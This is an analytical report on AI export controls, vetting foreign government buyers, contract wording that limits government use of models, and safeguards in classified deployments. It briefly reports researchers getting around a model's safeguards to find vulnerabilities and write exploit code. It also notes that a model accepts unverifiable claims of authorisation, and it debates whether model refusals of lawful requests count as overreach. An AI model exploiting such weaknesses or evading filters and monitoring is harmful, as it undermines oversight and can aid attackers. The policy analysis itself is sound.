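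In July it went much further for the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows every UAE government agency, including the Ministry of Defense, to receive advanced AI chips without a licence. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and its affiliate Core42 can do the same, but their approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless they become American companies. Government agencies can also more easily receive some police and security equipment and, according to Covington, certain cybersecurity products. BIS justifies the rule by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its investments in America and its efforts to stop smugglers from diverting goods. The rule has no condition about how the agencies treat people in the UAE. Since 2020 BIS has had a policy of weighing human rights in nearly all licence applications, but that review doesn't cover exports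 that need no licence.

The current rules date from November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that they formally repeal most of the Diffusion Rule, including its category for model weights. They also require licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, except for American-owned buyers, because BIS fears the chips will end up in China. BIS (2026) says it also wants to stop companies from getting around the controls by renting chips in third countries. Exporters therefore need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

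The resulting ranking of countries has little to do with repression. Brazil is a democracy whose Supreme Court convicted a former president in 2025 of plotting a coup. Brazil now faces a licence requirement that BIS waived for the UAE's defence ministry in July.

A foreign ministry has usually needed no licence to use a model only over the internet. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains the long-standing position that a company exports nothing when it runs software on its own American servers and lets foreigners use it without downloading it. So apart from a check against sanctions lists, only the developer vets most hosted sales.

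Since 2021, EU exporters have needed authorisation to sell cyber-surveillance products abroad, including those not on any control list, if they know that the buyer may use them for internal repression. But the rule covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance, which excludes general-purpose models.

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could control hosted models too. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and is limited to selected partners. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer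 (2026) says that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and that the government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order came because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

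On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). He withdrew the controls entirely on June 30, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then it had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to powerful models. It also found that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, the order kept very little from attackers, though officials had to act before anyone had run those tests.

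Lutnick's letters were about leakage and hacking, not any foreign government's conduct at home. The episode still matters for vetting because it shows that a seller can withdraw a hosted model within hours, at least if it is willing to cut off every customer. It also gives even friendly governments a reason to want their own weights or chips, which a seller can't withdraw. HSF Kramer raises the same worry about cutoffs for businesses and mentions Legion, a legal technology company that sued the US government after its Canadian teams lost access.

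### Gulf deals and OpenAI for Countries

The largest foreign deal began in May 2025, when the US and UAE presidents attended the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says G42 would lead the consortium building it. OpenAI's part is a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* calls it the first partnership under OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments build AI capability "rooted in democratic values". In return, the UAE agreed to invest in OpenAI's American data centres.

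Control of the site is split. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Commits to Giant U.A.E. Data Center in Global Expansion* reports that G42 funds the buildings while OpenAI and Oracle run the data centre. G42 probably owns the chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026). Epoch AI projects that the first 200 megawatts will start up in December 2026, with computing power equal to about 253,000 H100s, but its latest satellite image is a year old. The plan for the wider campus may also change. Sources told Reuters that the UAE was revising it after the Iran war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

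G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI and G42 were adapting ChatGPT for the UAE government. This version would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

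In November 2026 OpenAI signed four more agreements in Abu Dhabi. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes uses ranging from government permits to the investments of Mubadala, a state fund. Most of these uses sound like ordinary administration.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that the company will not allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes. These red lines apply to every deployment, including those under OpenAI for Countries, which is more than US export rules offer. But the statement doesn't explain how OpenAI would detect a violation or who decides what counts as persecution. OpenAI also promises to tell users when the law has made it leave something out, and to keep the balance of facts the same in every country, but only in products it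 provides directly to consumers. A version for Emirati officials might not come with either promise.

Saudi Arabia has bought mainly computing power, through Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports to Humain of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. That month xAI also agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain and to offer Grok across the country. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reports that Humain plans more than six gigawatts of capacity and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors.

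Anthropic treats accepting investment from the Gulf and building data centres there as separate questions. In July 2025 WIRED published an internal message in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told employees that the company would seek investment from the region. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf, because he thought they would put part of AI's supply chain in the hands of authoritarian governments. Qatar's sovereign fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, co-led another in February 2026.

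| Deal | What the Gulf side gets | Who controls the hardware | Conditions on leakage | Conditions on domestic repression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | A share in a large data centre | G42 probably owns the chips; OpenAI and Oracle operate the site | US export rules | OpenAI's red lines, for its own models only |
| ChatGPT for UAE officials | An adapted model | Not public | US export rules | The same red lines; the consumer promises may not apply |
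| Humain's chip purchases | Chips it can use for any model | Humain | Security and reporting requirements | None in the US announcement |
| Investment in Anthropic | Shares | Anthropic and its cloud suppliers | Amodei's opposition to large training clusters in the Gulf | Not applicable, as the investor gets no model |

Amodei's distinction is sound up to a point, because owning shares doesn't let an investor search anyone's records. But he admitted that the prospect of money in later rounds gives investors some soft power. OpenAI is more exposed to this. MGX bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that regional funds were discussing a stake in a further round of $20 billion to $30 billion when the November agreements were signed. If OpenAI's staff found an Emirati agency misusing a model, the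 company would have to confront a government that was its customer, its landlord and a potential investor.

### How vetting failed for commercial spyware

Governments and companies have already tried to vet foreign buyers of surveillance technology, with poor results. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, spyware that takes over a phone and reads everything on it. Israel's defence ministry must license each export, and NSO says it sells only to vetted state agencies for fighting crime and terrorism. In 2021 a group of news organisations and Amnesty International published an investigation based on a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers of interest to NSO's customers. A number's presence on the list didn't prove that the phone had been attacked, but Amnesty examined 67 phones and found traces of Pegasus activity on 37.

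Foreign policy undermined Israel's vetting of Pegasus exports. According to The New York Times, the defence ministry declined to renew Saudi Arabia's licence in 2020 because the kingdom had abused the spyware. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman then telephoned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, and Saudi Arabia regained access. Israel wanted Saudi help with its new agreements with other Arab states. The American rule for the UAE likewise rewards a military partner, so a developer shouldn't treat an export licence as evidence that someone has checked for domestic abuse.

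Confirming that the buyer was a lawful agency in a democracy didn't prevent abuse either. Poland's anti-corruption bureau acquired the Pegasus spyware in 2017. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later found that someone had used Pegasus to hack Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times in 2019, while he was running the main opposition party's election campaign. By then the governing party had spent several years bringing the courts under its influence, which a review of the bureau's legal mandate alone would not have revealed.

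One vendor's refusal also did little to protect a victim whose government could buy from another. Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, received infected messages linked to three spyware companies between 2011 and 2016. A UAE court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2018.

NSO said in 2021 that it had cut off five customers for misuse since 2016, at a cost of more than $100 million, so its procedure had some effect. But it relied heavily on complaints made after the harm was done, and outsiders such as Citizen Lab found many of the best-known cases. A developer that hosts its own model should be able to do better, because it can run the monitoring itself. But Pegasus is known to be spyware, while requests for a general model from a spy agency and a hospital could look much the same.

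### Six checks on a buyer

The US State Department published voluntary guidance in 2020 for companies selling products with surveillance capabilities to foreign governments, and developers can adapt much of it. Together with the failures above, it suggests six checks:

1. Identify the agency whose staff will use the system, and who gives them orders. "The government of the UAE" is too broad an answer. BIS's own rule approves ministries but not state-owned corporations or contractors, and a developer can be at least as specific.
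2. Read the laws that limit the agency. The developer needs to know who approves a search, how long an approval lasts and whether the person ever finds out. A local lawyer who doesn't depend on government work should confirm how this operates in practice.
3. Look for a recent case in which a court ruled against the government on something its leaders cared about, and see whether they obeyed. International ratings of judicial independence help to show the trend, but they lag behind events.
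4. Search the agency's record with earlier tools. For the UAE, this would turn up Mansoor's case and a 2019 Reuters investigation into former American intelligence operatives who helped the state hack its critics. For Saudi Arabia, it would turn up a former Twitter employee whom a US jury convicted in 2022 of acting as the kingdom's agent. A clean record means less in a country where no one is free to investigate.
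5. Find out who else could end up using the system. OpenAI said that Stargate UAE could serve a 2,000-mile radius containing up to half the world's population, as quoted in Capacity's *OpenAI to open first international Stargate data centre in UAE* (2025). That circle includes many governments that a review of the UAE would never consider.
6. Test whether the developer can leave. It should be able to switch off one customer without cutting off the rest, which Anthropic could not do by nationality in June. It should also know how much money it would lose.

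The developer shouldn't average these answers into a score, because an excellent contract doesn't offset the risk of supplying a secret police force. If the courts are weak and the agency has a record of abuse, the developer shouldn't supply anything that can search or rank residents, whatever the other answers are. If the remaining doubts are about onward transfer or withdrawal, it can supply only products it can take back. Staff whose pay doesn't depend on sales or fundraising should make the decision and repeat the checks after an election, a state of emergency or a change at the top of the agency.

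A government that is refused a general chatbot can often use an open Chinese model instead, and Albergotti points out that open models are getting small enough to run on phones. But a government can't download advanced chips, and few companies can make them. Refusal therefore has the most effect when the product is advanced chips, which US rules now let the UAE government obtain without a licence.

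### How reversible each form of supply is

| Form of supply | What the seller can do after a dispute | What the buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Close the account within hours | Past outputs, such as lists of names, and connected databases |
| Dedicated model on the seller's servers | Shut it down, though the buyer may have built more around it | The same, plus custom tools and trained staff |
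| Dedicated model on the buyer's servers | Stop updates; shut it down only if the seller kept that power | Possibly a working model |
| Transferred weights | Stop updates and support | A working model it can copy and alter |
| Chips | Refuse spare parts, service and the next order | Years of computing power for any model |

Hosted access is the only form of access that a developer can reliably end on its own, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit. Even then, the buyer keeps whatever the model has already produced. If an interior ministry has used a model to rank a million residents by loyalty, it can still act against those ranked least loyal after the developer closes its account.

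Weights are the hardest to take back, because they are easy to copy and the copies never wear out. The November rules removed their dedicated export category, so a developer giving weights to a foreign ministry may face fewer legal obstacles than in early 2025. Other controls still apply, and the June order shows that the Commerce Department can restrict a particular model by letter.

Chips age and a large cluster needs constant maintenance, so a supplier keeps some influence for a few years. But if OpenAI withdrew its models and engineers from Stargate UAE, G42 would still have the buildings and probably the chips. G42 could then run an open model on them, and OpenAI's red lines wouldn't apply to that model.

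### The same request from three governments

Suppose the interior ministries of three invented countries, Arden, Brenna and Corva, each request hosted access to a model that would read the phone records, border crossings and public posts of 200,000 people and flag anyone who may be planning political violence. If 100 of the people in each country are planning it, and the model flags 90 of them along with 1% of everyone else, its list would have 90 correct names and 1,999 wrong ones, so about 96% of the people on it would be innocent.

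| Check | Arden | Brenna | Corva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Police unit that answers to a parliamentary committee | Police unit whose new chief ran the governing party's last campaign | Security service that answers only to the ruler |
| Legal limits | A judge approves each investigation | The same, except in an emergency, which the government keeps renewing | A decree allows any search |
| Courts | Struck down a surveillance law, and the government complied | Ruled against the government, which then took over judicial appointments | Have never ruled against the ruler |
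| Record | One scandal, followed by dismissals | Spyware on an opposition politician's phone, and no charges | Prison terms for online criticism |
| Onward transfer | Logged sharing with allies | A contractor with ties to a minister | Shares data with neighbouring security services |
| Withdrawal | Simple | Simple now, but the ministry wants its own copy in two years | The ruler's fund owns part of the developer |
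| Decision | Supply, with limits and a yearly review | Refuse this system and offer a narrower one | Refuse |

The developer shouldn't approve the request automatically. Arden's police would have to clear 1,999 innocent people, which would take two officers a year at two hours per person. If the ministry hasn't budgeted for this work, the developer should ask what the ministry plans to do with the names.

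Brenna is the difficult case, since its courts still function and it may face a real threat. A developer could offer a tool that starts from a named suspect and a judge's order, instead of one that scans 200,000 people. An honest police unit would lose some leads but could still do most of its work. If the ministry insists on the scan, the developer has some reason to doubt that it wants the tool only for police work. If the developer supplies the scan because Brenna's courts are adequate today, it may later see the tool abused, as NSO did in Poland.

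This arithmetic doesn't apply in Corva, where the law may treat a peaceful opposition meeting as political violence. If it does, the 90 "correct" names belong to the people the developer should least want the model to find, and better accuracy would make the system more harmful. Corva's residents need protection from real attacks as much as anyone does, but the developer can't provide it without also helping the government find peaceful opponents. The developer could still consider a tool for processing building permits, provided that the security service can't use the permit records to punish critics.

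American export law could easily rank the three countries differently. If Corva were a close military partner with strict customs controls, its ministries might receive advanced chips without a licence, while Brenna's would have to wait for BIS to decide on their licence applications.

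## Writing the limits on government use

A developer that agrees to supply a ministry has to set out in the contract what the ministry may not do with the model. The developer's public usage policy is the natural starting point, but governments often ask for an exception, and the two sides negotiate its wording in private. The Pentagon's talks with Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2026 depended on a few words, most of which look harmless to non-lawyers.

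### How developers first opened their policies

At the start of 2024, the leading developers' own rules blocked much military and intelligence work. By February 2025, four of them had changed those rules, each by a different method.

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses alongside weapons development. That month, OpenAI removed the military ban but kept a ban on developing or using weapons, explaining that it wanted to allow work such as cybersecurity projects with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Because OpenAI changed its general rule, the change applied to the army of every country it supplied.

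Anthropic kept its general rules, but its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June of that year, lets it agree different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if it judges that the contract and the safeguards deal adequately with the potential harms. That month Anthropic announced its first exceptions as it made two Claude 3 models available to US intelligence agencies through Amazon. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, such as uncovering sabotage campaigns or giving early warning of military action, but still not for disinformation, weapons, censorship or malicious cyber operations. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier of Anthropic's framework below the one that requires its stronger safeguards.

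The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* repeats the clause word for word. Yet the exceptions had grown by January 2026, when the Pentagon's terms permitted offensive cyber operations. Nobody could have learned this by comparing the two public policies. The clause doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing its exceptions or list any use that Anthropic will refuse to every government.

Meta based its exception on nationality. It had banned military, warfare and espionage uses of its Llama models, but in November 2024 it lifted the ban for US national security agencies and their contractors, and soon afterwards for close allies. Because Meta publishes Llama's weights, it could do little to stop users who ignored these terms. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an older Llama model.

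From 2018, Google's AI principles ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". In February 2025, Google replaced both promises with a requirement, as Hassabis described it to Axios, that benefits substantially outweigh risks.

Anthropic's method allows the narrowest exceptions, down to one agency and one purpose, which suits a customer like the Centers for Disease Control. The method is also the hardest for outsiders to follow. OpenAI's deletion was far broader, but a journalist spotted it by comparing two web pages.

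### The instruction to allow "any lawful use"

Hegseth's January 9 memo reversed these negotiations, because the Pentagon now had its own wording for developers to accept. The memo (Department of War, 2026) gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to insert the clause. It also required the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Suppliers must be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to negotiate new limits for each one.

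The demand may cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, thinks this is a reasonable reading, since a model that refuses a lawful military request has the same effect as a contract that forbids it. She asks whether the contract or the developer's filter takes precedence when the contract allows any lawful use but the filter blocks one.

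Other developers accepted such terms while Anthropic was still resisting them. On February 23 Axios reported that xAI had agreed to the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems. The wording of xAI's contract isn't public, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later told his staff he assumed xAI would in effect offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. OpenAI's own agreement, signed on February 27, allows "all lawful purposes", with qualifications. *A Tale of Three Contracts* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that in early March neither xAI's nor OpenAI's model was ready for classified networks. Google accepted similar terms in April. The agreements the Pentagon announced in May probably contain such terms too, because the January instruction applied to those agreements.

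### The clause for civilian agencies

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the central purchasing catalogue, proposed much the same thing for civilian agencies. Its draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It barred the system from refusing a task on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but stated that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer could apparently have kept the refusals it had trained into a model, but would have struggled to justify a separate filter that enforced its usage policy.

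GSA withdrew the licence after industry objected. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June revision limited the government to using features the supplier sells commercially, for the purposes and work defined in each contract.

GSA issued the final clause in the autumn as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause took effect on October 19 and remains policy until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a regulation after another round of public comment. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. Will describes the late changes in detail and does not mention the lawful-purpose licence returning. But GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison, so a developer should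 check the licence paragraph in its own contract.

The final clause also takes precedence over a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service, including its usage policy, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A developer that wants to keep a particular limit should therefore negotiate it into the order. The March draft expressly let the two sides revise the licence for an individual order.

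Civilian agencies can still buy Claude. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reported in late October that they would get 40% off usage charges. The reseller Carahsoft publishes terms that require Claude's government customers to follow the Usage Policy and to answer Anthropic's reasonable requests for information about how they use the service. Anthropic's right to request this information is useful, but the Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy leaves little room for it.

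### Three ways to write a limit

Anthropic's contract relied on fixed prohibitions. The Pentagon could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, even where the law allowed it, and Anthropic wanted to keep the power to decide when a use was prohibited. Limits like these still apply if the law changes, and they cover gaps in it. Their weakness is vagueness. Mowshowitz notes that "domestic mass surveillance" is not a standard term in American law, and the definition used in the talks isn't public. The Pentagon also feared that a company with this power might switch off its model during an operation.

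OpenAI's February text defines its limits by existing law. The extract OpenAI published bars the Pentagon from using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But the Pentagon writes department policy, and the January memo set up a board that can waive requirements not found in statute. The Pentagon could therefore narrow this limit without changing the contract. The extract also rules out domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". That 1878 act already keeps the army out of most ordinary policing.

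Because the contract repeats the law, the Pentagon breaches the contract if it breaks the law with the model, and OpenAI may then terminate the agreement. But OpenAI doesn't gain a say in what the law means. Tillipman thinks this is why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's structure after rejecting Anthropic's.

OpenAI also maintains that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change could not loosen the limits. The extract only partly supports this. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 25, 2023, and a court might hold the Pentagon to that edition, but it names the surveillance laws without fixing a version. Mowshowitz reports that almost every legal opinion he saw rejected OpenAI's reading. The full contract might settle the point, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

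The March 2 amendment bars the Pentagon from deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", which current law largely allows. This gave OpenAI something close to a fixed prohibition in a contract based on lawful use. The amendment came after a user boycott and after hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Altman conceded that the original deal, negotiated in a few days, had been "rushed".

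The third design sets no limits beyond the law. It is the easiest to administer, because an officer who moves from one supplier's model to another's doesn't have to learn a new set of corporate rules. The Constitution and the surveillance statutes still bind the government. But where the law doesn't address a use, the developer has no grounds to object, and building a filter to block a lawful use might breach the contract.

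### Four phrases that decide what a limit covers

OpenAI's March amendment opens with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" and then bans domestic surveillance. The phrase could be emphasis, meaning that the Pentagon will not conduct such surveillance and that the law forbids it anyway. A Pentagon lawyer could instead read it as a condition, so that the ban covers only surveillance that the law already forbids. Tillipman finds the phrase unclear on its face, but thinks the rest of the agreement favours the lawyer's reading. Writing "in addition to the requirements of applicable law" would have removed the doubt.

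The amendment bars the model from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign agent's contacts in Chicago, and the answer includes files on forty Americans. Because the analyst intended to investigate the agent, the prohibition might not apply. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" may leave the prohibition with little effect unless the contract defines surveillance to include foreseeable by-products or sets rules for handling them.

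According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon offered in its negotiations with Anthropic to "retain the ability to override or disable the AI system" **as appropriate**. Anthropic's lawyers saw a loophole, because the Pentagon could decide that an override wasn't appropriate and then do without one. Mowshowitz agrees with the lawyers but recognises that the Pentagon might have a good reason to do without an override, such as keeping an enemy from seizing it. A contract can allow for that by naming the official who may waive the override and requiring written reasons.

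In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Brad Carson, a former congressman and senior Pentagon official, imagined how an "evil" Pentagon general counsel would get around the amendment. The lawyer would argue that analysing purchased records isn't "surveillance", because the amendment cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), where the term roughly means using a device to acquire the contents of communications. "Tracking" and "monitoring" are harder to get around, but both suggest continuing activity, so a single search might not count as either. The lawyer would also exploit the phrase "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit", which is weaker than "this prohibits".

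A court might not accept all of this. FISA defines "electronic surveillance", while the amendment refers to "domestic surveillance", so a judge could give the amendment's term its ordinary meaning. The lawyer's reading would also give the reference to commercially acquired information almost no effect, and judges dislike readings that make part of a contract pointless. Carson thinks the amendment improves on current law if both sides act in good faith. His exercise is still the right test for a drafter, because the Pentagon's lawyers will interpret the clause long before any judge does.

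### One search under six wordings

Suppose a Pentagon office has bought a month of phone location records for Tulsa, Oklahoma. The records identify phones by number, not by name. An analyst asks the model which phones were inside a particular mosque during Friday prayers and where each one spends the night. Three hundred phones match, and the overnight addresses are enough to identify most of their owners.

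Companies do sell such data. In 2020 Vice's Motherboard reported that a company selling location data to US military contractors had obtained some of it from a popular Muslim prayer app. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2018 that the government generally needs a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought. The agency had searched its purchased records of phones in the United States five times in two and a half years.

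The mosque search could still be illegal. The First Amendment protects worship, and the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records federal agencies keep on how people exercise First Amendment rights. But the 300 worshippers would have to find out about the search before they could challenge it.

| Wording | A cautious lawyer's reading | The reading of a lawyer who wants the search |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current public policy | Forbidden, because it covers movements, associations and "previously collected data" | Forbidden, unless a carve-out replaces the rule |
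| Anthropic's 2024 exception | Forbidden without a foreign intelligence purpose | Allowed if the office is looking for a foreign agent's contacts |
| Anthropic's limit for the Pentagon | Forbidden if the search is part of a wider programme | Allowed, because 300 phones are not "mass" surveillance |
| OpenAI, February | Forbidden as unconstrained monitoring of private information | Allowed, because the data was on sale and the search has a defined purpose |
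| OpenAI, March | Forbidden, because the ban mentions purchased data | Allowed, because one search is neither "tracking" nor "monitoring" |
| Any lawful use | Forbidden if the First Amendment or the Privacy Act forbids it | Allowed, because purchased data needs no warrant |

Anthropic's limit for the Pentagon is weaker here than its ordinary policy because of the word "mass". Few people would deny that repeating the search for every mosque in the country was mass surveillance, but the office could reach that point one modest search at a time. Among the Pentagon texts, OpenAI's March wording offers the best protection on paper, but it covers only "U.S. persons and nationals", so a foreign student at the same mosque may fall outside it.

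Purchased data was also the issue that ended Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon, according to Mowshowitz, whose account rests partly on private sources. Late in the talks, Anthropic offered to allow work under FISA, provided Claude did not have to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. The Pentagon was ready to drop most uses of "as appropriate" but insisted on that analysis. Three days after the talks collapsed, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon had agreed to its sentence on purchased data. The Pentagon may have changed its mind, or been unwilling to make the same concession to Anthropic. It may also read the sentence as Carson's imaginary lawyer does.

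A clause written with this search in mind would describe the act itself:

> The Agency shall not use the Model to identify, locate or profile people in the United States by their presence at a place of worship, political meeting or news organisation, or by their beliefs or associations. This applies to single and repeated searches, and to data from any source, including data the Agency has bought. A court may authorise a specific search.

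The reference to presence matters because, if the clause banned only sorting people by religion, the analyst could reply that he had searched by location. The last sentence lets honest investigators take a request to a judge. If somebody left a bomb at the mosque, for example, detectives would have good reason to ask which phones had been nearby. A further sentence could let them search first in an emergency and apply to the court within 48 hours.

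The word "associations" in this clause is broad, and a government lawyer might fairly complain that it covers the contacts of a suspected spy. The developer could exempt searches that start from a named suspect, but the ministry would then have a reason to name suspects freely.

### Who should draw the line

The Pentagon objects to company limits partly because nobody elected Anthropic's board. A developer also sees only part of a mission, so it may forbid something that would save lives. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* relayed a report that law enforcement agencies also felt stifled by Anthropic's usage policy. Altman accepted the Pentagon's position at least on operational decisions, telling his employees that they did not get to make them.

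Defenders of company limits reply that declining to do certain work isn't the same as commanding the army. Mowshowitz considers restrictions ordinary in defence contracts and the demand for "all lawful use" unusual. He argues that if the Pentagon wants a supplier that will follow every order, it should find a different one. Defenders also say that the law has gaps. It already permits the analysis of purchased data, which Carson expects language models to "turbocharge".

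Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle questions of surveillance and lethal force, rather than the parties to a contract. A contract binds only those parties, and they can amend it in private. The public learned of the OpenAI amendment from Altman's post on X. Her argument is convincing as a goal, but Congress has already failed to enact one limit on surveillance. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it.

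A developer that waits for Congress accepts the gap until Congress acts. The democratic objection is a good reason for the developer to set few limits, since it has little standing to decide which foreign targets matter or how a navy plans its supply routes. A ban on searching for worshippers, donors or reporters is easier to defend because it protects the people and institutions that make the government answerable to voters. It also barely affects the Pentagon's operations abroad, which reduces the fear of a shutdown in the middle of a battle. If Congress later passes a law on the subject, the contract can give way to it wherever the law protects people at least as well.

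### A drafting checklist

1. Describe acts instead of categories. "Identify, locate, rank or profile" leaves less room for argument than "surveillance". If a category is unavoidable, define it and state that definitions in other laws don't apply.
2. Cover data from every source, including bought, public and previously collected data.
3. Cover single searches. Avoid "mass", "unconstrained" and "bulk", or attach a number to them.
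4. Replace "intentionally" with "knows or should expect". Add a rule for results that turn up by accident, such as deleting them within a fixed time.
5. Decide whom the limit protects. "People in the United States" includes students and visitors whom "U.S. persons" may leave out.
6. Put a date on every law and policy that the contract cites, and require the government to follow whichever is stricter, the version of that date or the current one.
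7. Strike out "as appropriate", or name the official who decides, the grounds for the decision and the record that the official must keep.
8. State who interprets the limit while the two sides disagree. One compromise is to suspend the disputed domestic use until they settle the question, and let operations abroad continue.
9. Give the limit priority over any "lawful use" clause, and state that a refusal or filter that enforces it does not breach the contract.
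10. Extend the limit to integrators, their subcontractors and every later version of the model. Otherwise a 30-day update cycle could soon leave it attached to a model that nobody uses.
11. Check that notice or consent can't cancel the protection. Anthropic's 2024 policy banned scoring people on their trustworthiness, while the current one bans it "without notification or their consent". A ministry that announced its loyalty scores in advance might claim to comply.
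12. Attach a dozen sample requests, marked as allowed or forbidden, and make them part of the contract. The mosque search should be among them, and so should the bomb investigation.
13. Publish the wording and every amendment. OpenAI believed that antitrust law prevented it from comparing terms with Anthropic during the talks, but any developer can copy a published clause.

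## Keeping safeguards and monitoring in a classified deployment

Enforcing a contract's ban on a use requires someone to notice when a user attempts it. On an ordinary cloud service, the developer can do this itself because requests pass through filters it controls. On a classified network, the government decides who may see the requests, and it may also run the computers. Whether a safeguard still works there depends on where it is implemented. Liu, Yu and colleagues point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) that a limit in the software serving a model applies only to the provider's own service, while a limit trained into the weights remains when the model is run elsewhere.

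### What each layer can do on a closed network

Trained refusals are the easiest safeguard to keep in a classified deployment because they need no connection to the developer and no employee with a security clearance, but the model can judge a request only by what it can see. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. An intelligence officer's claim to be authorised is usually true, so the model has little to help it detect the rare false one. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions it adds on its own website made the model handle harmful requests better, so a ministry's copy without them may behave worse than the website version.

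Filters are programs, separate from the model, that check requests and answers, and some can block them. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their filters, so a developer can give one customer far more freedom than another without retraining the model. A developer that hosts the model can replace a filter at any time, but on a network the developer can't access, someone inside has to install the new one.

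Logs of who asked for what can reveal a pattern that no single request would, but they don't stop anything. Cleared staff can ask questions that a filter can't, such as why a fraud unit has loaded a list of political donors. But the government grants their clearances, and they may not be able to tell their own managers what they saw.

The developer may also be able to withhold the next model, or switch off the current one if the developer hosts it.

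| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon | OpenAI's cloud-only arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
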